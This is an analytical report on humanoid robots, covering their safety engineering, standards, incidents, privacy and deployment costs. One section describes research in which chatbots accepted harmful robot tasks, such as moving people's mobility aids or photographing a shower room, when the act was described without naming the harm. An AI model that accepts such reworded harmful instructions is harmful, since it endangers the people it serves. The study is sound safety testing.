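One view is that a robot needs social skill to be generally useful. People rarely give complete instructions, they change their minds, and they walk through the space where the robot is working. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025) makes the related point that a care robot has to be useful, acceptable to its users and able to fit in with the other people looking after them.

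The opposing view is that robots don't need social skills outside homes and care settings. Warehouse software can send a robot an item number and a shelf, so the robot has no request to interpret. A factory can keep people out of the robot's area, and a cleaning robot can work at night. Adding conversation to these machines would cost money and create new ways for them to fail.

Both views are partly right, because "social skill" covers both working with people and being good company. A capable robot, as defined at the start, has to do most household tasks, so it needs to understand requests, move predictably and accept correction, but it doesn't need to be good company. A partly capable warehouse robot needs few of these skills, which is one reason such robots are easier to sell first.

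### Unfair treatment and harmful instructions

A robot that adapts its behaviour to people can also act on stereotypes about them. Azeem and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, short descriptions of people and measured how likely each model was to choose particular robot behaviours. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work. Mistral had the robot show disgust on seeing a Muslim, Jewish, Christian or Iraqi person, and predicted that Jewish people and atheists would want the robot to keep far away. Both models rated a dirty room as more likely when the prompt used the word "gypsy" than when it used "Romani".

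The researchers also gave 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023. HuggingChat rated 10 of them acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four accepted a request to move people's mobility aids out of reach without permission. All four rejected "sexual predation", which names the harm, but two accepted an instruction that only described a harmful act, photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

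These models are now several generations old, and the team ran each prompt only once per condition and used no physical robot. The results are poor evidence of how often a 2026 robot would misbehave, but they are a good guide to what to test. Test instructions should describe the physical act, because few abusers would name the crime. Developers can also keep personal characteristics out of the model's prompt unless the task needs them, and have the model judge whether a task is acceptable before planning it. In these tests, the models stopped more of the harmful tasks when asked to make that judgment.

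### Over-trust and attachment

People tend to assume that a robot that speaks well also works well. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

People could easily make the same mistake with a household robot. Figure's robots failed 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes, and no one could have guessed that from a fluent voice. Over-trust also makes it less useful for the robot to ask for help, because a person who assumes the robot is right may agree to its suggestion without checking. If KnowNo asked a question in 67% of kitchen tasks and people answered one in ten wrongly, the share of correct plans would fall from 87% to about 80%. It would help if the robot gave its actual success rate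 at a chore before starting, and described each option in its questions without recommending one.

Owners' attachment to a robot is a problem when the company controls whether it keeps working. Jibo depended on the company's servers, and in March 2019 the robot began telling owners that the servers would soon be switched off. In Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, an owner complains that the company never emailed customers to explain that it was closing. Another owner, commenting on The Robot Report, compared the shutdown to "losing a member of the family".

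A robot that also cooks and cleans would be harder to lose, especially for someone who relied on it for care. Companies can reduce the harm by running basic functions on the robot's own computer and giving long notice before they end support. They should also not make a robot appear sad to sell a subscription, since the loneliest owners would be the most likely to pay.

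## Making the robot safe to work near people

An operator can make a factory arm safe by cutting its power, because brakes then hold the joints still. Cutting power to a two-legged robot makes it fall, possibly onto the operator.

Ordinary machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, but the safe state of a walking humanoid is a balanced standstill, which needs power, sensors and working software. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

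Even a controlled stop requires care. If the robot has one foot in the air, it has to finish the step first, and if it brakes too hard, it can tip over. The Unitree G1 that Ding and colleagues tested took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop.

Certifiers also want to know how often a safety system will fail. In a conventional emergency stop that Siemens uses as a reference, two switches cut the power, and the whole system should fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for a humanoid's balancing software.

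### The hazards of one robot

Safety engineers start by listing what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt someone and what would prevent it. The table lists these hazards, their severity and the safeguards for a 70 kg two-legged humanoid in a family kitchen.

| Hazard | Example | Main protection | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | It slips on a wet floor next to a child | Low weight, sitting down when unsure | Balance can fail without warning |
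| Crushing | It shuts a drawer on someone's hand | Force limits, no gaps that trap fingers | A trapped hand can't move away |
| Dropped loads | It loses its grip on a full pan | Grippers that stay closed without power | Hot contents can still spill |
| Hot or sharp objects | It turns round holding a knife | Lower speed, a ban on some tools | A blade cuts at very low force |
| Wrong actions | It gives someone the wrong medicine | A separate check of the plan, asking first | The movement itself looks normal |
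| Hijacking | An attacker takes control of the arms | Encryption, signed updates, limits that software can't change | New security flaws |

A robot releases far more energy by falling over than by dropping a pan or hitting someone with its arm. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 joules. A 5 kg pan that falls 1 m releases about 49 joules, and an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 1 m/s carries 2 joules.

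### Lighter limbs and lower speeds

Engineers can estimate the force of a collision by treating the person's body as a spring:

peak force = v × √(μk), where μ = (m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here v is the speed of the arm, k is the stiffness of the contact, and m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the arm and the body part. Suppose the 4 kg arm hits a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The table shows how the force changes. The figures are illustrative and aren't legal limits.

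| Collision | Peak force |
|---|---|
| Arm hits the chest at 1 m/s | 302 N |
| Same, at half the speed | 151 N |
| Same, with half the arm's effective mass | 218 N |
| Same, with a soft cover (5,000 N/m) | 123 N |
| Uncovered arm hits the head at 1 m/s (4.4 kg, 150,000 N/m) | 561 N |

In this example, a soft cover helps more than halving the speed does, and it works even if the software fails. The low gearing described earlier also helps, because it reduces the effective mass of the arm. The formula doesn't cover the case where a person is pinned against a wall and the motors can keep pushing after the first impact, so the robot also needs a limit on how hard its motors push.

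### A separate safety controller

Robot makers can't rely on the policy alone to enforce these limits, because the policy itself may fail. They therefore add a simpler controller that can overrule it.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company arrived at this design for its humanoid, Digit. Early versions had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall if it lost contact with the controller. The company later put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the safety computer meets performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. That rating covers the safety computer's functions but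 not the learned policy.

The fifth-generation Digit will also use an NVIDIA computer to detect people. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) also describes a pendant that lets a manager stop the robot instantly, and external systems that give it information about its surroundings beyond what its own sensors detect.

### Protected zones and safe postures

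Distance is the simplest protection. Ding and colleagues put a light curtain, a row of invisible beams, across the open side of their robot's work area. The standard ISO 13855 sets how far the curtain must be from the hazard:

S = K × T + C

- S is the minimum distance.
- K is the speed at which the standard assumes a person walks, 1.6 m/s.
- T is the time from the person breaking a beam to the robot standing still.
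- C allows for a hand reaching through before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, it is about 0.13 m.

Assuming a normal wireless delay, Ding and colleagues put T at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, which gives a distance of 1.9 m. At the longest delay the system allows before it treats the connection as lost, T is about 1.27 seconds and the distance is 2.2 m. If the humanoid is walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, it needs at least another half metre. A machine that stopped within 0.3 seconds would need only 0.6 m.

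Few kitchens have that much space, so a home robot has to depend more on being light, soft and slow.

For workplace safety, Agility designed the fifth-generation Digit robot to put down its load and squat in a seated position when it meets a safety situation it can't interpret, Black reports. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

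A sitting robot has a much shorter distance to fall, so cutting its power should be far safer. But to sit down, the robot needs working balance software and somewhere to put its load, and it has to detect that it can't interpret the situation. Sitting therefore shortens the dangerous period but doesn't eliminate it.

In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility claims to have solved "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot recognises people nearby and makes itself harmless. But in June 2026 NVIDIA said that final third-party certification was still to come, and Agility's Digit 5 robot doesn't ship until 2027. Until independent certifiers approve it, buyers should treat cooperative safety as a design goal.

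### Why learned policies are hard to certify

Engineers can list the states of a simple safety switch and work out what happens if each part breaks, but they can't do this for a network with billions of parameters that takes camera images as input.

Developers could test a robot's control policy by measuring how often it fails, but that takes a very long time. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a developer needs about 3 million hours of operation without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would take about four months. The next performance level up, e, requires a failure rate ten times lower, which would take the same fleet more than three years to show. Retraining the policy or moving the robots to a different kind of place could invalidate the evidence.

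Developers can also train a second network to monitor the robot. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) built one that predicts whether a G1 humanoid could stop safely from its current position. They recorded the robot carrying objects from a conveyor, then simulated an emergency stop from many moments in the recordings. In five new runs on the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but mistook 30.0% of the safe ones for unsafe, so a robot that stopped at every warning would very often stop unnecessarily.

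Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter setting, which recognised over 99% of unsafe moments, satisfies a demanding industrial safety level called SIL 2. That seems too generous. The monitor reached 99% only in simulation, where the same setting recognised 62% of safe moments. In another simulated test, a floor with more grip cut recognition of unsafe moments from 88.8% to 74.7%. These percentages also don't account for computer and sensor failures. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the monitor's developers, accept in a later paper that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide the evidence a certifier needs.

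For now, the practical approach is to certify the simpler controller around the policy. That controller can limit the robot's speed, force and distance from people, but it can't detect errors that stay within those limits, such as handing someone the wrong pills.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including personal care robots | First published in 2014 |
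| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU, including for homes | Applies from January 2027 |

The existing standards leave a gap for humanoids in factories. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively. The first part of ISO 10218 also excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

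ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap, but only in workplaces that keep the public out. The draft excludes household robots and robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator controls entirely, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person always steers remotely. A second part will cover how companies install the robots. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the first part as a European standard.

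ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU regulation is law, and it requires makers to protect safety software against tampering. It will also require an outside assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning.

China is moving towards binding rules of its own. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write these standards by 2028. On 2 December, Xinhua reported that the industry ministry was seeking comments on plans for nine mandatory standards, on subjects including ethics, electrical safety and mechanical safety.

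### Injuries and a disputed warning

Fences and power switches don't make conventional robots completely safe. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes how a 63-year-old worker died in 2018 after entering a robot cell to check a repair while the robots were running.

Humanoids have already hurt people at public shows. In mid-2026, a robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a young boy in the stomach. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, cites local reports that the robot was a Unitree G1 and that the boy wasn't seriously hurt. Lim also reports that a dancing G1 injured a child with its arm in March.

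*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". That may well be true, because a robot replaying a fixed routine will kick whether or not a child is in the way. A barrier would have prevented the injury without any improvement to the robot's AI.

The most serious allegation against a humanoid robot company, still unproven, comes from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he sued Figure in November 2025, alleging that it dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. According to Futurism, he also claims that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator door.

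Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. The company also says it will discredit the allegations in court. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that no court has tested the claims at trial.

### Hijacking

Someone who hacks a robot may be able to make it move as well as steal its data. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth system that several Unitree robots, including the G1, use to connect to Wi-Fi. The robots shared built-in encryption keys, so an attacker nearby could take full control of one and use it to infect others within range. Unitree replied that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

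In the same month, the security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 was sending sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without telling its owner. The US Federal Communications Commission has since added Chinese robots to its import ban list, Black reports. A ban based on the maker's country doesn't ensure that other companies' robots are secure.

Research on robot safety still concentrates on collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer looked at cybersecurity. But an attacker who can change a robot's force limits can undo its physical protections, so the safety controller should accept changes to its limits only from someone physically at the robot.

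### What home robots record and who can watch

Besides camera images, a home robot may record speech, a map of the home and its own movements. Developers want these recordings as training data.

A remote operator who takes over a robot generally sees its live camera view. 1X says that owners of its NEO humanoid must approve each connection, and that they can mark areas as off limits and have the software blur people. These controls are useful, but blurring a face doesn't hide a letter or a medicine bottle. Blurring also protects people better if the robot does it before sending the images.

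Recordings can also reach people the owner never expected. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that workers labelling images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had shared some online, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said the images came from special development robots, whose users had agreed in writing to send it data.

China's proposed ethics standard would require informed consent, automatic protection in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data. Makers would also have to delete data after a set time and destroy any that remained when a robot was scrapped. Owners elsewhere should ask for the same protections, and check whether the robot still works if they refuse to share recordings for training.

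### Which settings open first

Factories and warehouses are the easiest places to start because they can train their staff, keep visitors out and put up barriers. When Agility Robotics described its approach, before it unveiled the fifth generation of its Digit robot, every Digit at a customer's site still worked behind barriers. The company plans to expand first to staff-only areas of shops and hospitals, then to places open to the public, and eventually to homes.

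This order suits Agility, which sells to industry, but it also follows from the standards. ISO 25785-1 will give factory buyers a standard to check a balancing robot against, but it won't cover shops open to customers. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, before the standards are ready. The article also quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who says children, pets and clutter make homes much less predictable.

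A company can sell a home robot before a standard exists for its design. 1X has already done so with NEO, which weighs about 30 kg. In the same 0.8 m fall, NEO would release about 235 joules, less than half as much as the 70 kg robot. The first humanoids in homes will therefore probably be lighter and weaker than those in factories, which limits the chores they can do.

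## Putting partly capable robots to work

A partly capable robot can pay for itself if its owner picks a job it can do and has someone ready to help when it gets stuck. Before putting one to work, a company has to choose the task and the site, decide how much human help to provide, and work out the price. Once the robot is running, the company has to learn from what goes wrong. Few companies have reached that stage, because most humanoids on the market don't do productive physical work.

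### How many humanoids companies ship, and what for

Trackers disagree about the number of humanoids for 2026. The Chinese industry body that Jungco cites counted more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half of the year. Counterpoint Research counted just over 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months, including 16,000 in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. That leaves about 22,000 for the first half, little more than half the Chinese figure. The two trackers probably either define humanoids differently or count them at different points, one when they leave the factory and the other when they reach a customer.

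Manufacturers' forecasts are inconclusive. Agibot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 units in 2026, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint put Agibot's market share at 43% in the first half and 28.8% in the third quarter, which works out at about 14,000 Agibot humanoids by the end of September. However, Agibot's forecast may include non-humanoid robots.

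All the counts show fast growth. The research firm Omdia put deliveries at about 3,000 in 2024 and over 14,500 in 2025, as The world this wiki summarises. Counterpoint's total for nine months of 2026 is equivalent to about 51,000 a year, close to the 50,000 that The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* forecast Chinese companies would sell.

The Economist estimates that about 60% of humanoids go into data collection, research and entertainment. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the third quarter's growth, and the Chinese state was the biggest buyer in 2025. The Economist's *China is spending big* describes the machines as costly and "mostly useless", and says China is making them in the hope that later ones will be cheap and useful. Shipment figures are therefore a much better guide to how many robots companies can build than to how much work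 the robots do.

### Choosing a task and a site

BMW puts each new robot through four stages, according to BMW Group: an assessment on paper, tests on real BMW tasks in the robot maker's laboratory, a brief trial in a plant and then a pilot. BMW chose the body shop at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for its first humanoid pilot. Automated carts already delivered nearly all the parts there, and the staff were used to new machines.

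The robot, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three at a time on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. It had to place each part to within 5 mm. The pilot led to extra barriers and a better 5G connection, according to The Next Web (2026).

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots handled over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots. One robot would need about six months of ten-hour weekday shifts to reach 1,250 hours, so the two probably took turns.

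Figure's target was 84 seconds for each cycle of three parts, but the average comes to 150 seconds. The robot may have spent much of the difference waiting for the line. Figure also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift, but it didn't report either result in its announcement. A robot that only just met the 99% target would fail about twice in a shift of 240 cycles, so it would have to fix its own mistakes to avoid human intervention.

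BMW has since moved on to a less predictable job. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes Figure 03 picking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a first demonstration and gives no success rate.

In Leipzig, BMW is testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, in component manufacturing and high-voltage battery assembly. BMW planned to start the pilot in the summer of 2026. Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* says the battery work still has to move from a test area into the factory itself.

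Mercedes-Benz tried a similar sorting job on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid from the US company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the right order. One Google DeepMind model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Parada (2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*) presents the second model as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model.

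Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose how many trials it ran, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. The rate also depends on what counts as a success. If it is 96% for a single bracket, a container of ten would be completely correct only 66% of the time.

Still, 96% is much better than a similar robot managed on less restricted work. An Apollo running the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 model succeeded in 68% of general attempts to pick things up from a table, 46% from the floor and 76% from a shelf, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The newer model probably explains some of the difference, but so does handling only one kind of part.

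In June 2026, Agibot tested eight robots at a tablet factory in Nanchang, where they loaded, unloaded and moved parts around the clock for six days. Agibot reports that they separated good products from faulty ones without error. But the test totaled at most 1,152 robot-hours, too few to reveal much about wear.

Partly capable robots have the longest record of use in warehouses. Agility's Digit has worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Digit mainly moves totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use to carry goods. *'Hardest-working' humanoid robot hits milestone after moving 100,000 warehouse totes* (Lam, 2025) reports that Digit had moved over 100,000 of them at one GXO warehouse in Georgia by November 2025.

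A paid contract after a pilot is better evidence of usefulness than the pilot itself. Toyota's Canadian factories signed one for Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, in February 2026, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics announces agreement to deploy Digit humanoid* (2026). Amazon, an early investor in Agility, has completed several pilots of the robot. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was still an active customer, Agility said it looked forward to working with Amazon again once the next Digit was ready.

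Amazon also has its own robot model. HumanoidMegaHub reported on 5 December 2026 that the model has 62 billion parameters and already runs on 500 robots. That is a large deployment for a model of this size, but we can't tell from the number of robots how often people have to help or whether the work goes faster. If the model uses all its parameters and each takes up one byte, a Thor computer would need at least 227 ms to read them once. A warehouse could instead run the model on a server in the building, which is harder to do in a home.

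### Deciding how much human help to provide

People can operate a robot remotely all the time, help it only when it gets stuck, or take over for particular chores. 1X chose the third approach for its household humanoid, NEO, whose owners can schedule a remote expert to guide it through a chore it can't do alone. TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* cites early reports that test versions of NEO relied heavily on teleoperation for most of what they could do, but it gives no figures for deliveries or success rates.

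Scheduled help is expensive because it takes up one person for every robot. At an illustrative $20 an hour, one hour of expert help a day would cost $7,300 a year, exceeding the price of the $20,000 robot in under three years. 1X may accept this cost for a while, since each session can also produce training data.

Remote assistance is cheaper because one person can look after many robots. The number depends on how often the robots stop and how long each problem takes to fix:

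robots per helper = (60 × u) / (f × m)

Here f is the number of stoppages per robot-hour, m is the minutes of help each stoppage needs, and u is the share of time the helper can be busy. The table assumes u is 70%, which leaves some slack for when several robots stop at once.

| Stoppages per robot-hour | Minutes of help each time | Robots per helper |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.7 |
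| 1 | 3 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 21 |

The last two rows show why long stoppages matter even when they are rare. A remote helper can free a badly held box in a few minutes, but someone on site has to pick up a robot that has fallen over.

A robot can need a lot of human help even when its success rate sounds high. At the BMW robot's average pace of 72 parts an hour, a robot that dropped or misplaced 4% of parts would fail 2.9 times an hour. If each failure took three minutes of help, one person could cover about five robots. If the robots fixed three quarters of their mistakes themselves, one person could cover 19.

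Partly capable robots are harder to use in homes. Figure's robots failed at 44% of chores in unfamiliar homes. If a chore takes 15 minutes and each failure needs ten minutes of help, one helper could cover only two or three robots at a time. Owners can provide some of this help, but they are buying the robot to save themselves work.

Robots also lose time waiting for help. Suppose one helper covers 14 robots that each stop about once per hour of work. If the stoppages are random and repair times vary widely around an average of three minutes, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 3.6 minutes before help begins. The robots are then out of action about 10% of the time, twice as long as if help always came immediately. Sharing a larger team of helpers among more robots would shorten the wait, because the helpers are less likely to all be busy at once.

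### What an hour of robot work costs

Agility went public in November 2026, and its filings give the clearest view of what a humanoid costs. The company has contracts worth over $300 million to rent out 1,000 fifth-generation Digits over three years, or $100,000 per robot each year, including software and maintenance. Crowe reports that customers can also buy a robot for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

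The table shows the cost per hour of use, assuming that one remote helper, at $30 an hour, covers ten robots. The purchase price is spread over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last.

| Cost per hour | 2,000 hours a year | 4,000 hours a year | 6,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental, including repairs | $50.00 | $25.00 | $16.67 |
| Rental plus supervision | $53.00 | $28.00 | $19.67 |
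| Purchase and deployment | $22.00 | $11.00 | $7.33 |
| Software and repairs after purchase | $18.00 | $9.00 | $6.00 |
| Purchase total plus supervision | $43.00 | $23.00 | $16.33 |

A single shift on weekdays is about 2,000 hours a year. To reach 6,000 hours, the robot has to work more than 16 hours every day.

Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, estimates that a US warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes and benefits. At that rate, a rented Digit costs about twice as much per hour as a worker if it runs one shift a day, and roughly the same if it runs two. This assumes the robot works as fast as a person, but Jungco reports that humanoids are still less efficient than people in most uses. If a Digit did 70% as much work per hour as a person, its cost at 4,000 hours a year would rise from $28 to $40 for the work a person does in an hour, and it would have to run roughly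 16 to 20 hours every day to break even.

The table uses the same figures to show how many minutes of human help a rented robot can need per hour before it costs more than the person it replaces. It assumes the worker costs $26 an hour and the helper costs $30, again with 30% slack, so each minute of help costs about 71 cents.

| Robot's speed compared with a person | 2,000 hours a year | 4,000 hours a year | 6,000 hours a year |
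|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | None, already too expensive | 1.4 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 70% as fast | None, already too expensive | None, already too expensive | 2.1 minutes |

At these prices, a robot that is 70% as fast as a person and needs three minutes of help an hour has to work about 6,200 hours a year, or 17 hours every day, to break even. A customer might still want the robot if they can't find workers, or if the job injures people.

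Renting protects the customer if the robot wears out early. If a purchased Digit lasted three years instead of five, its total cost at 6,000 hours a year would rise from about $16 to $21 an hour. Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, mostly deployed robots, by $2.8 million in 2025, which gives some reason to worry about this. Sankar suspects that older robots are leaving service before their expected five years are up.

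Agility pays once for the materials in a fourth-generation Digit, which cost $125,000, and collects a $100,000 fee every year. Black calls these figures a mismatch, but the fees total $300,000 over the three-year contract. The fifth generation will need about $150,000 of materials at first. Installation adds $15,000 and servicing $15,000 a year, bringing Agility's direct costs to $210,000 over the contract. If the company also paid for the remote helper, at 4,000 hours a year, it would have about $54,000 left per robot to help cover the factory, research and salaries.

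Agility has to spend about $150 million on materials for this contract before the fees arrive. It hopes to cut the cost of materials to $75,000 per robot when it makes 1,000 a year, and to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. At $30,000, direct costs would average $24,000 a year over five years, or $12 an hour for a robot that works a single shift. Humanoids could then be worth using in many more places, including small firms that don't run at night. But to reach that cost, Agility must first find customers for thousands of more expensive robots.

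The $300 million isn't guaranteed either. It comes from a single customer that Agility hasn't named, and depends on Agility meeting milestones and delivering certain features. As each robot goes into service, the customer will also receive warrants (rights to buy Agility shares), which work like a discount.

Agility sold only $1.8 million of goods and services in 2025 and made an operating loss of $140 million. About $1.1 million of the sales went to investors and other related parties. The revenue category that includes rental fees came to $213,349, including some for training and other services. Even if all of it had been rent, it would have paid for only about 25 months of one robot's time at the current rate of $8,500 a month. Agility plans to have 800 of the new robots at work in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030.

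### Whether robots in use get better

Companies often argue that a deployed fleet of robots improves through the data it collects. In November 2024, Figure's chief executive, Adcock, said that Figure 02's performance at BMW would "only improve" with more robots and data. The robot was then making up to 1,000 placements a day, according to BimmerLife's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 flexes upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024).

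The final figures for the pilot work out at an average of 720 parts per ten-hour shift. The earlier figure was a maximum, and the average may include a lot of waiting, so the lower rate doesn't mean the robot got worse. But the published numbers don't show any improvement.

Figure learned how to build a better robot. The forearm failed more often than any other part, so for Figure 03 the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. It hasn't published failure rates for the two designs, so outsiders can't measure the gain.

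Agibot reports the clearest measured improvement. Its first workstation took about four months to set up, and copies took one to two weeks. This makes each new deployment much cheaper, but the time savings probably come more from engineers reusing their work than from robots learning from experience. The savings also apply to copies of the same job, and a different job might take months again.

Robot models are clearly improving for reasons other than working for customers. Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than its previous model's, depending on the task. Those were laboratory tests, and the company didn't attribute the gains to robots working for customers. Physical Intelligence has shown that robots can get faster and more reliable by practising, which supports the general idea that robots can improve through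 work. But its robots practised chosen tasks under company supervision, and a customer may not want its robot to experiment.

A company could test the claim by putting a new policy on a randomly chosen half of its robots, leaving the old policy on the rest, and counting the stoppages on the same work. Suppose the old policy causes one stoppage per robot-hour and the new one causes 0.8. If stoppages are independent, about 350 robot-hours with each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten robots, five on each policy, could do that in seven ten-hour shifts. To find out whether the learning carries over, the company should repeat the test at a site that contributed no data.

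If fleets learn as their makers hope, the gains could be large. When Xiaomi doubled its collection of handheld-gripper recordings, failures fell by about 19%. Suppose Digit's stoppages fell by the same percentage each time its operating hours doubled. The 1,000 robots under contract, each working 4,000 hours a year, would add 12 million hours over three years to the 65,000 Agility already has. That is about 7.5 doublings, which would cut stoppages by 80% and let each helper cover five times as many robots.

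This is probably too optimistic, because Xiaomi's recordings came from many kinds of places and tasks, while those robots would mostly repeat a few jobs for one customer. The extra data could make Digit very dependable at moving totes but teach it little about folding laundry.

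## Whether partly capable robots would come before fully capable ones

The robot Digit already moves boxes for paying customers, and no robot yet does most household and light industrial work reliably in unfamiliar places. In that weak sense, partly capable robots have come first. People who expect robots to arrive gradually usually mean more than this, and they often treat three separate claims as one.

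| Claim | Status in December 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: some partly capable robot exists before any capable one | Already true | Nothing could now |
| Spread: partly capable robots become common before capable ones exist | Open | A capable robot appears while most general-purpose robots are still in laboratories, shows and pilots |
| Cause: the use of partly capable robots is what produces capable ones | Open | The first capable robot learns mainly from people, simulation or its maker's own test robots |

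A million general-purpose robots doing paid work seems a reasonable threshold for calling them "common". *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that pace, companies would make about a million in 2028. But the trend is probably anomalous, according to the report, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

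The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional work in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Large repeat orders from customers who had finished their pilots would support the claim that partly capable robots will spread before fully capable ones arrive, but growing shipments would not if most of the robots went to laboratories and theme parks.

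The causal claim needs a different test. A developer could train one policy on recordings from robots at work and another on an equally expensive set of recordings of people, then test both on chores and in homes that appeared in neither set. If the policy trained on recordings of people did better, that would be evidence against the claim, however many robots were at work.

### The case for gradual arrival

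A company that can sell a limited robot depends less on its investors' patience. So far, such sales have hardly mattered. Agility's sales in 2025 were about 1% of its operating loss, so investors are paying for nearly all of its development. Early revenue would matter much more if investors lost interest, because companies with a limited but profitable robot could carry on.

Robots at work also run into failures that rarely occur in laboratories. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours. In a laboratory with ten robots, each running 2,000 hours a year, it would occur about twice a year, too rarely to work out the cause. In a fleet of 1,000 robots working 4,000 hours each, it would occur 400 times. This is a good argument that deployment would make robots more reliable, but a weaker one that it would widen the range of tasks they can do, since 1,000 robots moving boxes will never have to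 handle wet laundry.

Hardware gets cheaper as more of it is made. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000. Four-legged robots have already become much cheaper. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers undercut Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and that the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

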